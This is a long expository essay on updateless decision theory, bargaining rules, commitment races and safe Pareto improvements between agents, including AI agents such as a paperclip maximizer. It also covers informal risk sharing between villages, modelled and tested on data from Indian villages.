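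According to another comment there, a logical prior is very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write. But Dai was asking which decision theory he should follow himself. The commenter thought that question much harder, because a human has no programmer whose ignorance could serve as a starting point, and a newborn child has no useful opinion about digits of pi.

### A veil over who one is

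Each agent could go further and disregard even which agent it is. Rawls called this a veil of ignorance. Behind it, the paperclip maximizer does not know whether it wants paperclips or staples. If it thinks both equally likely, and values a staple as much as a paperclip, it will want each universe to produce whichever of the two that universe can make more of. The paperclip maximizer should therefore hand over its universe.

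It should do so even if everyone had always known the digit. An agent behind the veil who knows the digit is odd still prefers a half chance of 10²⁰ staples to a half chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips. Omega's calculation is then irrelevant, and so is the idea that the two agents would have exchanged anything.

The veil also removes *p* from the example with states A and B. Someone with an equal chance of being either agent in state A expects 5 units if agent 1 takes everything and 0.5 if agent 2 does, however likely A was. But the answer now depends on the scale chosen for each agent's utilities. If agent 2's utilities are multiplied by 20, state A is worth 10 to agent 1 or 20 to agent 2, so agent 2 takes everything.

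It is also unclear which identities an agent behind the veil should consider possible. If the universe could produce 10³⁰ thumbtacks, someone who might have been a thumbtack maximizer would want them made, even if no such agent existed. An agent that does not know its own goals also needs a way to weigh all the goals it might have before it can choose a policy. If it gives them equal weight, it may have to give everything to an agent that wants as much pain as possible, just because pain takes few resources to produce.

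### Ngo's five proposals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo arrived at the idea of the veil while considering how a group of idealized agents could merge into one. He listed five proposals, each meant to fix a problem with the previous one.

The first proposal is to maximize a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights set by a bargaining solution. This is inefficient if the agents have different beliefs, so the second lets the weights change with the evidence, as Critch's robot does.

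Ngo objected that this still misses exchanges like the one in Dai's puzzle. His third proposal adds that each agent must honour the commitments that logically earlier versions of itself (those that had worked out less) would have made. But then each agent would like its earlier versions to have committed first and to have accepted only deals that favoured it.

Under the fourth proposal, agents also honour the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. Nobody behind the veil would have wanted a destructive race to commit first. But at the limit of this approach, agents disregard their values, beliefs and position, and only a prior is left. Ngo asked how an agent that does not know who it is could know what its prior is.

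His fifth proposal is to choose a prior because others would choose it too. This makes the prior a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Ngo thought that the prior should be easy for many kinds of agent to reason about, and that nobody should be able to suspect it was picked to favour a particular agent.

A commenter did not see how this answered the objection to the fourth proposal. This proposal answers it by choosing a prior as a convention, like driving on the left, instead of searching for one the agent already had. Agents have reason to use the chosen prior as long as enough others do. Ngo admitted that the resulting ideal agent would be impossible to compute, and left approximations for later.

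Martín Soto, another researcher working on updateless reasoning, replied that several priors might look equally natural. If one of five such priors is slightly better for one agent and slightly worse for the other, the first agent has a motive to commit early to using only that prior. In the example with states A and B, agent 1 would do better in state A if everyone used a prior with even odds, and agent 2 would do better with one that made A 95% likely. If both priors seem natural, the agents have to bargain over which to use, and they can no longer settle this by asking what they would have agreed under the right prior.

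Soto also doubted that a veil would always discourage aggression. Someone behind it might turn out to be a powerful agent or a weak one, so if some powerful agents would gain enough from making threats, a policy of threatening will look best on average. Ngo answered that this would be the optimal outcome. Soto disagreed. An agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips could gain more than everyone else lost, but Soto did not think it would be best to turn all his resources into paperclips.

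This is the problem of comparing utilities again. Ngo's answer follows if the agents' utilities belong on one scale, and Soto's example is a reason to doubt that they do. Soto allowed that a veil might still prevent most races to commit in the actual world. But he objected that the proposal does not guarantee this for every possible group, so one would have to show it from facts about the agents who exist.

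### Freezing a prior too early

Soto makes a more general criticism, which applies even to a single agent that knows which prior is its own. If an updateless agent's prior leaves out something important or is badly wrong about it, the agent will follow a bad policy even after it has learned better. Soto was arguing against the idea that very capable AIs will avoid conflicts over commitments simply by being updateless.

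Soto described a trade-off. An agent that lets its choices depend on a digit of pi can use the digit to solve problems. But if its choice about whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging also depends on the digit, it loses the benefit of cooperation between its possible selves. It can use some kinds of information and disregard others, but it has to decide which. If it decides after looking at everything, its decision will depend on what it has seen, which is what it was trying to avoid. If it decides beforehand, it can rely only on its prior.

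Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of this branch of decision theory, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it learns as much as any other agent and responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely, but argued that its earlier self may choose those responses badly, because it has to choose them before it knows much about the situations in which it will use them.

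Greater intelligence may help less than one would expect. Soto compared the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which does not get easier as the player improves. More capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other. If they start from different priors, they may follow incompatible policies, each of which looks best to the agent that follows it.

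Another reply proposed that an agent should use everything it can calculate and disregard only what it has observed. It would then pay in a counterfactual mugging that used a coin but refuse in one that used a digit of pi, and the paperclip maximizer would keep its universe. The proposer accepted that the agent would sometimes lose by following this rule, but thought that bargains over mathematical facts would be rare and that an agent could often make an explicit commitment when one came up. An advantage of the rule is that it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one can always separate calculation from observation. He also pointed out that other agents might not follow the rule, and an agent that did could lose out to them.

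Soto left open whether agents that update would last longer than agents that stake everything on their prior. The latter resemble gamblers who maximize expected wealth by betting all of it, and such gamblers tend to go broke. But agents that always adjust to what others do may lose their resources to anyone prepared to exploit this. Neither side of the discussion had experiments to settle the question.

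### Learning which prior to use

Soto's collaborator Abram Demski also thinks a frozen prior is dangerous. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) begins with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega returns every week, asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week for which it predicted the agent would pay.

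An updateless agent considers the thousandth payment as good a deal as the first, as long as it still values money the same. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for a possibility that the coin ruled out two years earlier. Demski expects many people who would pay once to become uneasy at this point, and even more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

He also describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having policies that update on what they learn, including the policies they would follow on Earth. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives this world a probability of 1%. A policy of paying in the original mugging is worth $4,950 on Earth, so the agent will refuse to pay there if the lizards' reward is above about $490,000. The agent keeps using the 1% even if it has lived on Earth all its life and never seen any sign of the lizards.

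An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds. Demski concludes that people who say updateless agents pay in counterfactual muggings are assuming that nothing else in the prior interferes. The claim that such an agent would hand over its universe in Dai's puzzle depends on the same assumption, because the agent's prior may include another agent that punishes this exchange.

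Demski considers one remedy, in which the agent disregards what it has learned recently but eventually takes account of every fact. It would pay Omega for a while and later stop. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximizer would give up its universe if the staples maximizer arrived soon after the calculation, but not if it arrived much later. Demski does not endorse this as a strict requirement. An imaginary critic in the post objects that such an agent would want to rewrite itself to keep disregarding the facts. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with a broad prior probably wouldn't.

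Demski also suggests, crediting Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, that the prior could be treated as the result of a bargain between the possible worlds it contains. A world that would give up $100 so that another could gain $10,000 need not agree to do so every week forever. A world like the lizards', which demands a great deal from all the others, might get less weight than it would otherwise. The losing world has no reason to agree to the mugging alone, so the mugging would have to be part of a larger bargain. Demski calls this analysis hand-wavy and leaves the details as an open problem. The bargain between worlds would also need a disagreement point and a bargaining rule, so it could not settle how two agents should choose those.

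Demski's main argument is that people do not know which prior they should be using. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use the same prior as humans, but cannot tell which of two candidates that is. If the AI committed permanently to an even mixture of the two, it might cause what humans would consider a catastrophe. The designers would want it to find out which candidate was right and use that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which initial probabilities they can endorse.

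This supports a different way of imagining the earlier position. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who have failed to think of some possibility. They propose that when such an agent becomes aware of it, the agent should ask what prior it ought to have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It should then follow the policy, among those still open to it, that would have been best by that prior.

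One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can predict what the other will do. The second driver gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she never will, so she commits to driving straight. When the predictor keeps going, she considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

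Suppose she should have assigned crazy predictors a probability of *c*. Then the policy of never swerving had an expected value of −10*c*, and that of swerving when the other driver keeps going had an expected value of −1. She should therefore swerve if *c* is above one tenth. An agent that ignored the new possibility would drive on and might crash.

But a normal predictor can take advantage of her open-mindedness. If it foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it will keep going to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from such manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, because an agent that cares more about avoiding exploitation may have to follow a policy it now considers a mistake.

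They also describe awareness as different from ordinary evidence. An agent that had already considered both results of a coin toss has no reason to revise its prior when it learns that the coin landed tails. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that, in the original formulation, an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on how it should set priors.

The paperclip maximizer might try to keep its universe by this second route, arguing that on reflection it should never have given any probability to an even digit, because the digit could never have been even. The staples maximizer could reply that an agent unable to calculate the digit had no better estimate than 50%. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to future work, so their proposal does not settle which argument is right.

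## Which bargain would have been struck, and who could fix it first

Two agents who agree on how much to disregard can still disagree about the deal they would have made. This is easy to miss in Dai's puzzle, where the two agents' positions mirror each other, but few pairs are so symmetric.

### Four rules for dividing one prize

Take states A and B once more. In A, the agents can divide a prize worth 10 units to agent 1 or 1 unit to agent 2, and B is the mirror image. Suppose both agents accept that their imagined bargain should give A a probability of 75%, and that without a deal each would get nothing. Every rule in the table gives agent 2 all of B. If agent 2 also gets a share *s* of A, the expected utilities are

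7.5(1 − *s*) for agent 1 and 2.5 + 0.75*s* for agent 2.

The best possible results, which matter for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, are 7.75 for agent 1 and 3.25 for agent 2.

| Rule | Expected utilities | Agent 2's share of A | Its share if the agents would otherwise have halved each prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7.5, 2.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.26, 2.62) | 17% | 10% |
| Perles-Maschler | (5, 2.75) | 33% | 18% |
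| Egalitarian | (2.95, 2.95) | 61% | 33% |

If the state turns out to be A, agent 1 can cite Nash's rule to justify keeping the whole prize, while agent 2 can cite the egalitarian rule to claim most of it. Both can say they are only honouring the deal they would have made.

The axioms do not settle which rule to use, because each rule lacks a property that another has. The egalitarian rule's result also depends on the units of utility. Measuring agent 2's utility in units a quarter of the size would quadruple its figures, and the rule would then give agent 2 none of A.

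A shared custom or design could settle which bargain two agents would have struck. If two fishing villages have always halved whatever they shared, they would probably have halved this year's catch too. Two AIs might share a bargaining rule because their designers copied it from the same textbook. Without either, one would have to predict how the negotiation would have gone. That can depend on who makes the first offer and who can wait longer, and those details don't exist for a negotiation that never took place.

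### Agents that learned different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when two agents both try to be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. In its simplest game, each player chooses B or S. If both choose B, they get (4, 1), if both choose S, they get (2, 2), and otherwise they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the higher total, while both choosing S is more equal. Tossing a coin to decide between these two outcomes gives an average of (3, 1.5), which has the highest product of the two players' payoffs. An agent could reasonably defend any of the three.

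Fairness does rule out some outcomes. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second would have a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player, so no impartial rule would choose it.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four repeated games using two learning methods. One method accounts for how the other player is learning. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, finds a cooperative policy that maximizes a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes a partner that seems to depart from it. They then paired agents that had trained separately. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs typically still cooperated. In the other two, which had several defensible outcomes, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they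 pursued different ones. In a game about collecting coins, the tit-for-tat agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt at a more equal division for cheating and punished it.

The tit-for-tat agents and some of the others knew each other's rewards exactly, so they failed for some reason other than misunderstanding what their partners wanted. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about a meeting between an agent that considers Nash's solution fair and one that prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

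Stastny and colleagues also tried a more flexible agent, which accepts several measures of welfare and switches at random when it notices that its partner is following a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if no measure was acceptable to both. But an agent that accepts two measures will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so flexibility prevents breakdowns but makes the agent easier to exploit. The experiments used small games and a hand-written switching procedure. They show that well-meaning agents can fail in this way, but give little idea of how often more capable ones would.

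### Changing the fallback

The last column of the table shows how much the disagreement point matters. Agent 2's egalitarian claim falls from 61% of A to 33% if the agents would have halved each prize without an early deal. In a real negotiation, the parties can also change the disagreement point.

When Anna and Ben first bargained, Anna's own system was worth 12 to her and Ben's was worth 2 to him, and Nash's rule gave Anna 33 and Ben 9. Suppose someone offers them free tools that would make each builder's own system worth 3 units more to that builder. The fallbacks would rise to 15 and 5, but Nash's rule would then give Anna 30 and Ben 10. Anna should turn the tools down because they would leave her with 3 units less.

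Ben could also threaten to wreck both their separate systems if the talks fail. If Anna believes him, the fallbacks drop to zero and Nash's rule again gives (30, 10). Ben gains a unit from the threat, even though carrying it out would hurt him too.

An agent may even refuse resources it could use. This can happen under a rule that gives more weight to whichever party brings more to the bargain and then maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice has 11 units of a resource and Carol has 10, and each one's utility is proportional to the amount she receives. Alice's utility gets the larger weight, so she would receive all 21 units. Omega then offers 5 more units to Alice and 7 to Carol. Accepting would leave them with 16 and 17, and Carol would receive everything. Alice therefore refuses the gift, although it would increase what both of them bring to the bargain.

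Fixing the disagreement point before the gift arrives would prevent Alice's answer from affecting it, but the parties would have to agree on which earlier moment counts, and each will prefer one at which their own fallback was strong. If the bargain is imaginary, they also have to guess which gifts and threats there would have been.

### The race to commit

An agent can avoid the argument about rules by committing before the other does. Suppose two agents will divide 10 units equally unless one makes an irrevocable demand for 8. The table gives agent 1's utility first.

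| | Agent 2 stays flexible | Agent 2 demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays flexible | (5, 5) | (2, 8) |
| Agent 1 demands 8 | (8, 2) | (0, 0) |

If agent 1 demands 8 units first and agent 2 sees this, agent 2 does best to accept the remaining 2. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. If they have to choose without seeing each other's move, in one equilibrium each demands 8 with 60% probability. They then clash 36% of the time and expect only 3.2 units each, compared with the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

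An agent that rushes to commit also has less time to think. It might bind itself to punish any demand above the other side's Nash share as extortion, and realize only afterwards that an honest partner could make such a demand because it prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Both sides would be better off if they both thought longer before committing, but each has to worry that the other will use the time to commit first.

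In this race, one side commits alone to take more from the other, unlike the two agents in states A and B, who both gained by agreeing in advance.

If agents honour commitments they never made, each can claim to have committed first without having committed to anything. Agent 2 can say that it would once have committed itself to accepting no less than 61% of A. Agent 1 can reply that even earlier, when it had worked out less, it would have committed itself to giving nothing. Neither has a record of making such a commitment, and each can always claim an earlier one than the other's. Ngo's veil of ignorance was meant to discourage this, but an agent behind the veil still needs a rule for dividing the gains.

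### What bargaining theory predicts

The economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle in which each party tries to convince the other that it cannot retreat. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalizes this idea. Two parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and then decides whether to do so. If both stand firm, they reach no agreement.

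Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. A party that thinks the other will probably back down has little reason to moderate its own demand.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result by assuming that a player loses a little by committing. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) sets out their argument in two steps. Suppose two players will split 100 units evenly if neither commits, and a player who commits loses 1 unit. Neither player will commit to demanding 50 or less, because staying flexible is always better.

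Now consider a demand for 70. It yields 69 against a flexible opponent and −1 against one who has demanded more than 50. The player could instead demand all 100 with a probability of 70% and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, this yields

0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 50 = 84.3,

and against a committed one it yields at least −0.7. It is better in both cases. The same reasoning eliminates every other moderate demand, so each player will either demand everything or stay flexible.

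This leaves three possible outcomes. In two of them, one player demands everything and the other yields. In the third, each demands everything 98% of the time, so they clash in about 96% of cases and each gets one unit on average. If attempts to commit sometimes fail, both players always try to commit. When each attempt has a 90% chance of success, they clash in 81% of cases.

Pei shows that moderate demands can return if the same players keep meeting. In his model, each division becomes the default for the next negotiation, so a player who gives in sets a precedent that the other can use later. If the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period. They must occasionally do something else, because a player who was certain to face a demand for half would avoid that reduction by not committing,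 and the opponent of a player who was certain to stay flexible would demand everything. Pei proves that these equilibria exist, but not that players will find them. The result also offers little to a paperclip maximizer that will only ever bargain over one universe.

Commitments that wear off threaten fairness less. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that begin with incompatible demands and agree only when one side's commitment happens to lapse. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become.

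*Preemption or Wait and See?* examines when negotiators choose to commit to a demand. Two parties will share a surplus of unknown size, and each can either commit now or wait until they both see how large it is. The negotiation breaks down if an early demand exceeds the whole surplus, but committing early is still the dominant choice if the uncertainty is small. If the uncertainty is large, the outcome depends on the distribution of possible sizes and on how risk-averse the parties are.

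Suppose the other party is going to wait, and two parties who wait split the surplus evenly. If the surplus will almost certainly be about 10, demanding 9 is nearly safe, while waiting brings only about 5. If the surplus is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 20, the best demand is 10, which succeeds half the time and so brings 5 on average, the same as waiting. A risk-averse party would rather wait. So ignorance of the facts, which made early agreement valuable in states A and B, can also discourage one-sided commitments.

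### Accepting less without rewarding the other side

A demand for 8 units whatever happens is an unconditional commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) contrasts such commitments with conditional ones, which are harder to construct but can achieve more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate if the other player does can lead to cooperation, while an unconditional promise cannot. The remedies for incompatible demands are also conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. This may be impractical, and two agents might also implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

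Yudkowsky's proposal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) assumes that both agents know each other's source code. They play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where constant cooperation gives them (12, 12) and constant defection gives them (8, 8). An agent that considers (12, 12) fair should refuse an offer of (9, 14), even though 9 is more than it would get from constant defection. If others could see in its code that it would accept, they would never offer it anything better.

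But the other agent might sincerely believe that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting this would reward agents for adopting ideas of fairness that favour themselves. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like (10, 11) instead. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing by insisting, and both agents still do better than 8. More generally, an agent can accept a series of deals that are increasingly unfair to it, as long as each is also worse for the other side than the one before.

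The agent has to consider the other side's alternatives when it draws up the list. Selling a customer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not penalize the customer if the shop next door will sell them the other half on the same terms.

Armstrong proposed a variant that wastes less. Each agent gets the share that the other considers fair for it, which in this case gives (11, 12). Both agents prefer that to (10, 11). A commenter objected that under this rule an agent loses nothing by assigning the other a smaller share, so nothing deters it from threatening to do so. The commenter added that an agent with even a little spite would assign a smaller share unprompted. Yudkowsky's penalty gives each agent a reason to be fair. The more the agents trust each other's honesty, the smaller the penalty can be.

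Neither version includes a rule for deciding which bargain is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks what to do when another agent has a different one. How much the agents lose by disagreeing depends on how different their definitions are. In the example with A at 75%, suppose agent 1 considers Nash's rule fair and agent 2 prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Armstrong's variant then gives them (6.26, 2.5), which is close to the frontier. If agent 2 is an egalitarian instead, they get (2.95, 2.5). Agent 1 then gets 4.55 units less than it considers fair, and agent 2 gains nothing from that loss.

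Another policy applies the same principle to an opponent who has already committed. The agent first tries to coordinate on a fair joint policy. If that fails, it makes sure the other side gets slightly less than the fair policy would have given it, and otherwise pursues its own interests.

The game of Chicken from the previous section shows how this would work. A driver who swerves alone gets −1, and each driver gets −10 in a crash. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect −0.5. Suppose one driver has instead committed herself to going straight. The other can respond by also going straight slightly more than 5% of the time. The committed driver then expects a little less than −0.5, so she would have done better to accept the coin toss. The driver who responds this way expects about −1.45, compared with −1 from always swerving.

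This can deter only someone who can read the policy before committing. If the other driver is already committed and never considered the policy, carrying it out risks a crash without deterring anyone, like the failed threats that troubled Gauthier. Each driver might also use the policy to enforce a different idea of fairness, and then they would again be racing to commit first.

### Renegotiating when demands clash

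A safe Pareto improvement leaves the parties free to bargain as hard as before and changes only what happens if they fail to agree. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates it with two parties about to fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Each would be as likely to get the territory as before, without the harm of fighting.

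The paper's main question is whether self-interested agents would choose such arrangements. In another of its examples, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting for them. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. Both get nothing if they do not meet. The assistants may each insist on their own owner's favourite slot because they expect the other to give way, and if both insist, there is no meeting.

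DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step to the assistants' programs. Each program reads the other's code and works out what would happen if both stuck to their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as meeting in the third slot, they carry it out. Otherwise they play their original strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate does not weaken a player's position, provided that the other side's program does not respond to this willingness by bargaining harder.

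The players could still disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of improvements it would accept, and a fixed rule picks an efficient option from those both accept. They show that players have no reason to refuse an outcome called the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this is (1, 1). The first player loses nothing by accepting (1, 1) instead of no meeting, because the second player gets no more than it would if the first had won outright. But the first player's acceptance has to depend on the other program, because if it always accepted (1, 1), it might get that when it could have had its favourite slot.

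This guarantee can be modest. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two countries that can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. Giving one country all the territory is efficient but leaves the other with nothing, so the guarantee is (0, 0), which spares both countries the war but does not secure any territory for either. Under some beliefs, neither country has an incentive to accept anything more generous to the other.

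Anna and Ben would gain nothing from the guarantee, because some efficient outcomes leave one of them with zero, which is worse than building separate systems. Dai's agents would gain nothing either. Each expects 5 × 10⁹ units if both keep control, but some efficient policies leave one of them with none. The guarantee limits the damage from destructive conflicts, but it does not produce the exchange that the staples maximizer wants.

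It also requires that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs and can recognise a program that renegotiates. They must commit simultaneously, so the theorem does not cover an agent that commits first. Each agent must also treat its own choice of program as no evidence about the other's. Agents that honour deals they never made often do so because they expect others to decide as they do, so the theorem does not apply to those agents.

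## Keeping an agreement that one side now regrets: models and experiments

The programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied carry out whatever their owners wrote into them. Most bargainers have to rely on each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the two fishing villages did sign their agreement in spring, and the village with full nets now regrets it. No court will enforce the agreement. Even if that village is not disposed to keep its word, it may have a selfish reason to share the fish, because its own nets may be empty next autumn.

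### When sharing enforces itself

Suppose a fair coin toss determines each autumn which village catches 3 units of fish and which catches 1. A village that eats *c* units gets a utility of ln *c*, the natural logarithm of *c*, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The fish cannot be stored, and a village that once refuses to share must live on its own catch forever. Both villages value utility a year from now at δ times utility today. The discount factor δ can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another year.

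If the villages always share equally, each eats 2 units a year, which is worth

ln 2 + δ ln 2 + δ² ln 2 + … = ln 2/(1 − δ).

The village with 3 units could keep them instead. It would then get ln 3 this year and, in every later year, an even chance of ln 3 or ln 1. Since ln 1 is zero, keeping the fish is worth

ln 3 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × ½ ln 3.

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ shows that sharing is at least as good if

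ln 2 ≥ (1 − δ/2) ln 3, or δ ≥ 2(1 − ln 2/ln 3) ≈ 0.74.

Giving away one unit lowers the lucky village's utility by about 0.41 this year. In each later year, sharing gives it about 0.14 more utility on average than living alone. The village therefore shares only if all the later years together count at least 2.8 times as much as the present one.

Less patient villages can still share, but not equally. The table shows the best lasting agreement in which the lucky village always gives the same amount.

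| Discount factor | Gift from the lucky village | Fish eaten by each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 3 and 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.59 and 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 2.16 and 1.84 |
| 0.74 or more | 1 | 2 and 2 |

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) proves the general condition behind this calculation. If any constant division of the total can last, the equal one can, because a party with less than half has more to gain by leaving when it is lucky. Patience and risk aversion both make equal sharing easier to sustain. A greater risk of bad years does too, as long as the best possible catch stays the same, because it makes life alone worse without increasing the temptation to leave.

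The threshold of 0.74 depends on the threat of permanent exclusion. If the villages went back to equal sharing after five years, the threshold would rise to about 0.81. If they went back after two, no amount of patience would be enough, because the defector would lose less from two years without insurance than it would gain by keeping its fish.

A threat of permanent exclusion may be hard to believe, since exclusion also hurts the other village and both would gain by starting again. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) describes an alternative in which the villages continue the arrangement. Of the terms that would last, they use the ones that are worst for the defector, which leave it no better off than it would be alone. The other village gets the most that any lasting terms could give it, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

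### Weights that move only when they have to

Two villages with equal utility weights would choose to share the fish equally. With logarithmic utility, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives each village a share of the fish equal to its share of the weight. But if the villages are too impatient, an agreement with fixed equal weights will fail, because the lucky village will leave.

In 1988, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out the best wage contract for an employer and a worker who can both walk away from it. Ligon and colleagues extended their solution to two households that share risk. In each state of the world, neither party would rather leave if the weights on their interests fall within a certain range. If last year's weights fall within this year's range, the parties keep them. Otherwise, they change them by the smallest amount that brings them into the range. A party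 that would otherwise leave therefore gets just enough extra weight to stay, and keeps it until the other party would otherwise leave.

Adding a third kind of year, in which each village catches 2 units, shows how the new weights persist. The three kinds are equally likely. Equal sharing now requires a discount factor of at least about 0.81. If it is only 0.75, the village that catches 3 units gets a larger share *h* of the 4 units and keeps that share until the other village catches 3. For the lucky village, staying is worth (8/3) ln *h* + (4/3) ln(4 − *h*), and leaving is worth ln 3 + ln 6. The two are equal when *h* is about 2.21. The table shows what each village eats under this rule and two others, with village 1 first.

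| Catch | Fixed equal weights | Weights that move when necessary | Fresh bargaining each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 2), but village 1 leaves | (2.21, 1.79) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2), and village 1 had the last big catch | (2, 2) | (2.21, 1.79) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 2), and village 2 had the last big catch | (2, 2) | (1.79, 2.21) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 2), but village 2 leaves | (1.79, 2.21) | (1, 3) |

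Fresh bargaining produces no gifts here, because once the boats are in, any gift leaves the giver worse off. Fixed weights would give the villages full insurance, but only if something forced them to stay. The moving weights are a compromise between the two. They stay fixed by default, as in a machine built to maximize a weighted sum, but change when one party could do better alone. In Critch's robot, by contrast, the weights change with the accuracy of each owner's predictions, and neither owner can leave.

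In the second row of the table, both villages have caught 2 units, yet village 2 gives 0.21 to village 1. It is in effect repaying part of the 0.79 it received when village 1 had the big catch. Ligon and colleagues call such arrangements "quasi-credit", because rural lenders often keep no written records, ask for no collateral, and delay or forgive a debt when the borrower has a bad year. In the example, village 2 stops repaying as soon as it has a big catch.

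Repayment makes a lucky village more willing to help. If the villages based each year's gift only on that year's catch, a village with 3 units would give at most 0.70. Gifts alone provide about 92% of the utility that full insurance would add, and repayment raises this only to about 94%. In a later working paper, Thomas and Worrall similarly found that, for parameter values consistent with evidence from three villages in southern India, a simple scheme of gifts and loans does almost as well as more complicated ones that are better in theory.

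The rule also makes the original bargain less important. Suppose village 1 negotiated well and started with 70% of the weight. Its share falls to about 45% the first time village 2 has a big catch, and from then on the weights move between 45% and 55%, just as they would have after an equal start. Kocherlakota proves a general version of this. If no constant division can last, every efficient arrangement leads to the same long-run pattern, whoever had the advantage at first. Otherwise, the parties eventually settle on a constant division. Two parties who are free to leave may therefore have less reason to argue over Nash's rule and its alternatives than two who will be permanently bound. But Kocherlakota does not try to explain how they would reach an efficient arrangement, and never giving anything is also an equilibrium.

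### Why a single bargain is different

None of this helps Dai's staples maximizer. The paperclip maximizer expects no second universe, so it loses nothing by refusing, and it would stay in the agreement only if its own goal received all the weight.

A very small chance of another round would change this. Suppose that Omega might come back with a new digit and a new universe, and that a refusal now would end all exchanges between the two agents. The paperclip maximizer loses 10¹⁰ paperclips by handing over control, and each later round is worth about 5 × 10¹⁹ to it, so it should hand over control if the chance of another round is above one in five billion. In the example with states A and B, where agent 2 gives up half a unit in A, the chance has to be at least 18% if the agents would otherwise bargain over each state as it came.

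These thresholds explain why people may feel that the paperclip maximizer should honour the deal. Almost every agreement in ordinary life carries some chance of another round, and intuitions formed from such agreements may not apply when there is no such chance. The calculations do not show that the intuition is wrong, but they show that someone who relies on it has to set aside every expectation of future dealings.

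### Insurance in Indian villages

If two households pool all their risks, each household's consumption depends on their total income, not on who earned it. In 1994, Robert Townsend tested this on data from Indian villages. Household consumption followed the village total fairly well, but it also rose and fell with the household's own income, so the villagers had less insurance than full pooling would provide.

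Ligon and colleagues used Townsend's data from three villages to test whether the freedom to leave could explain the gap. They treated each household as sharing risk with a single partner, the rest of the village. They estimated how each household's income varied and used its first-year consumption to set its initial weight. Then they used its actual income and the rule about weights to predict its consumption in later years. They chose the discount factor, risk aversion and penalty for leaving that made the predictions fit best.

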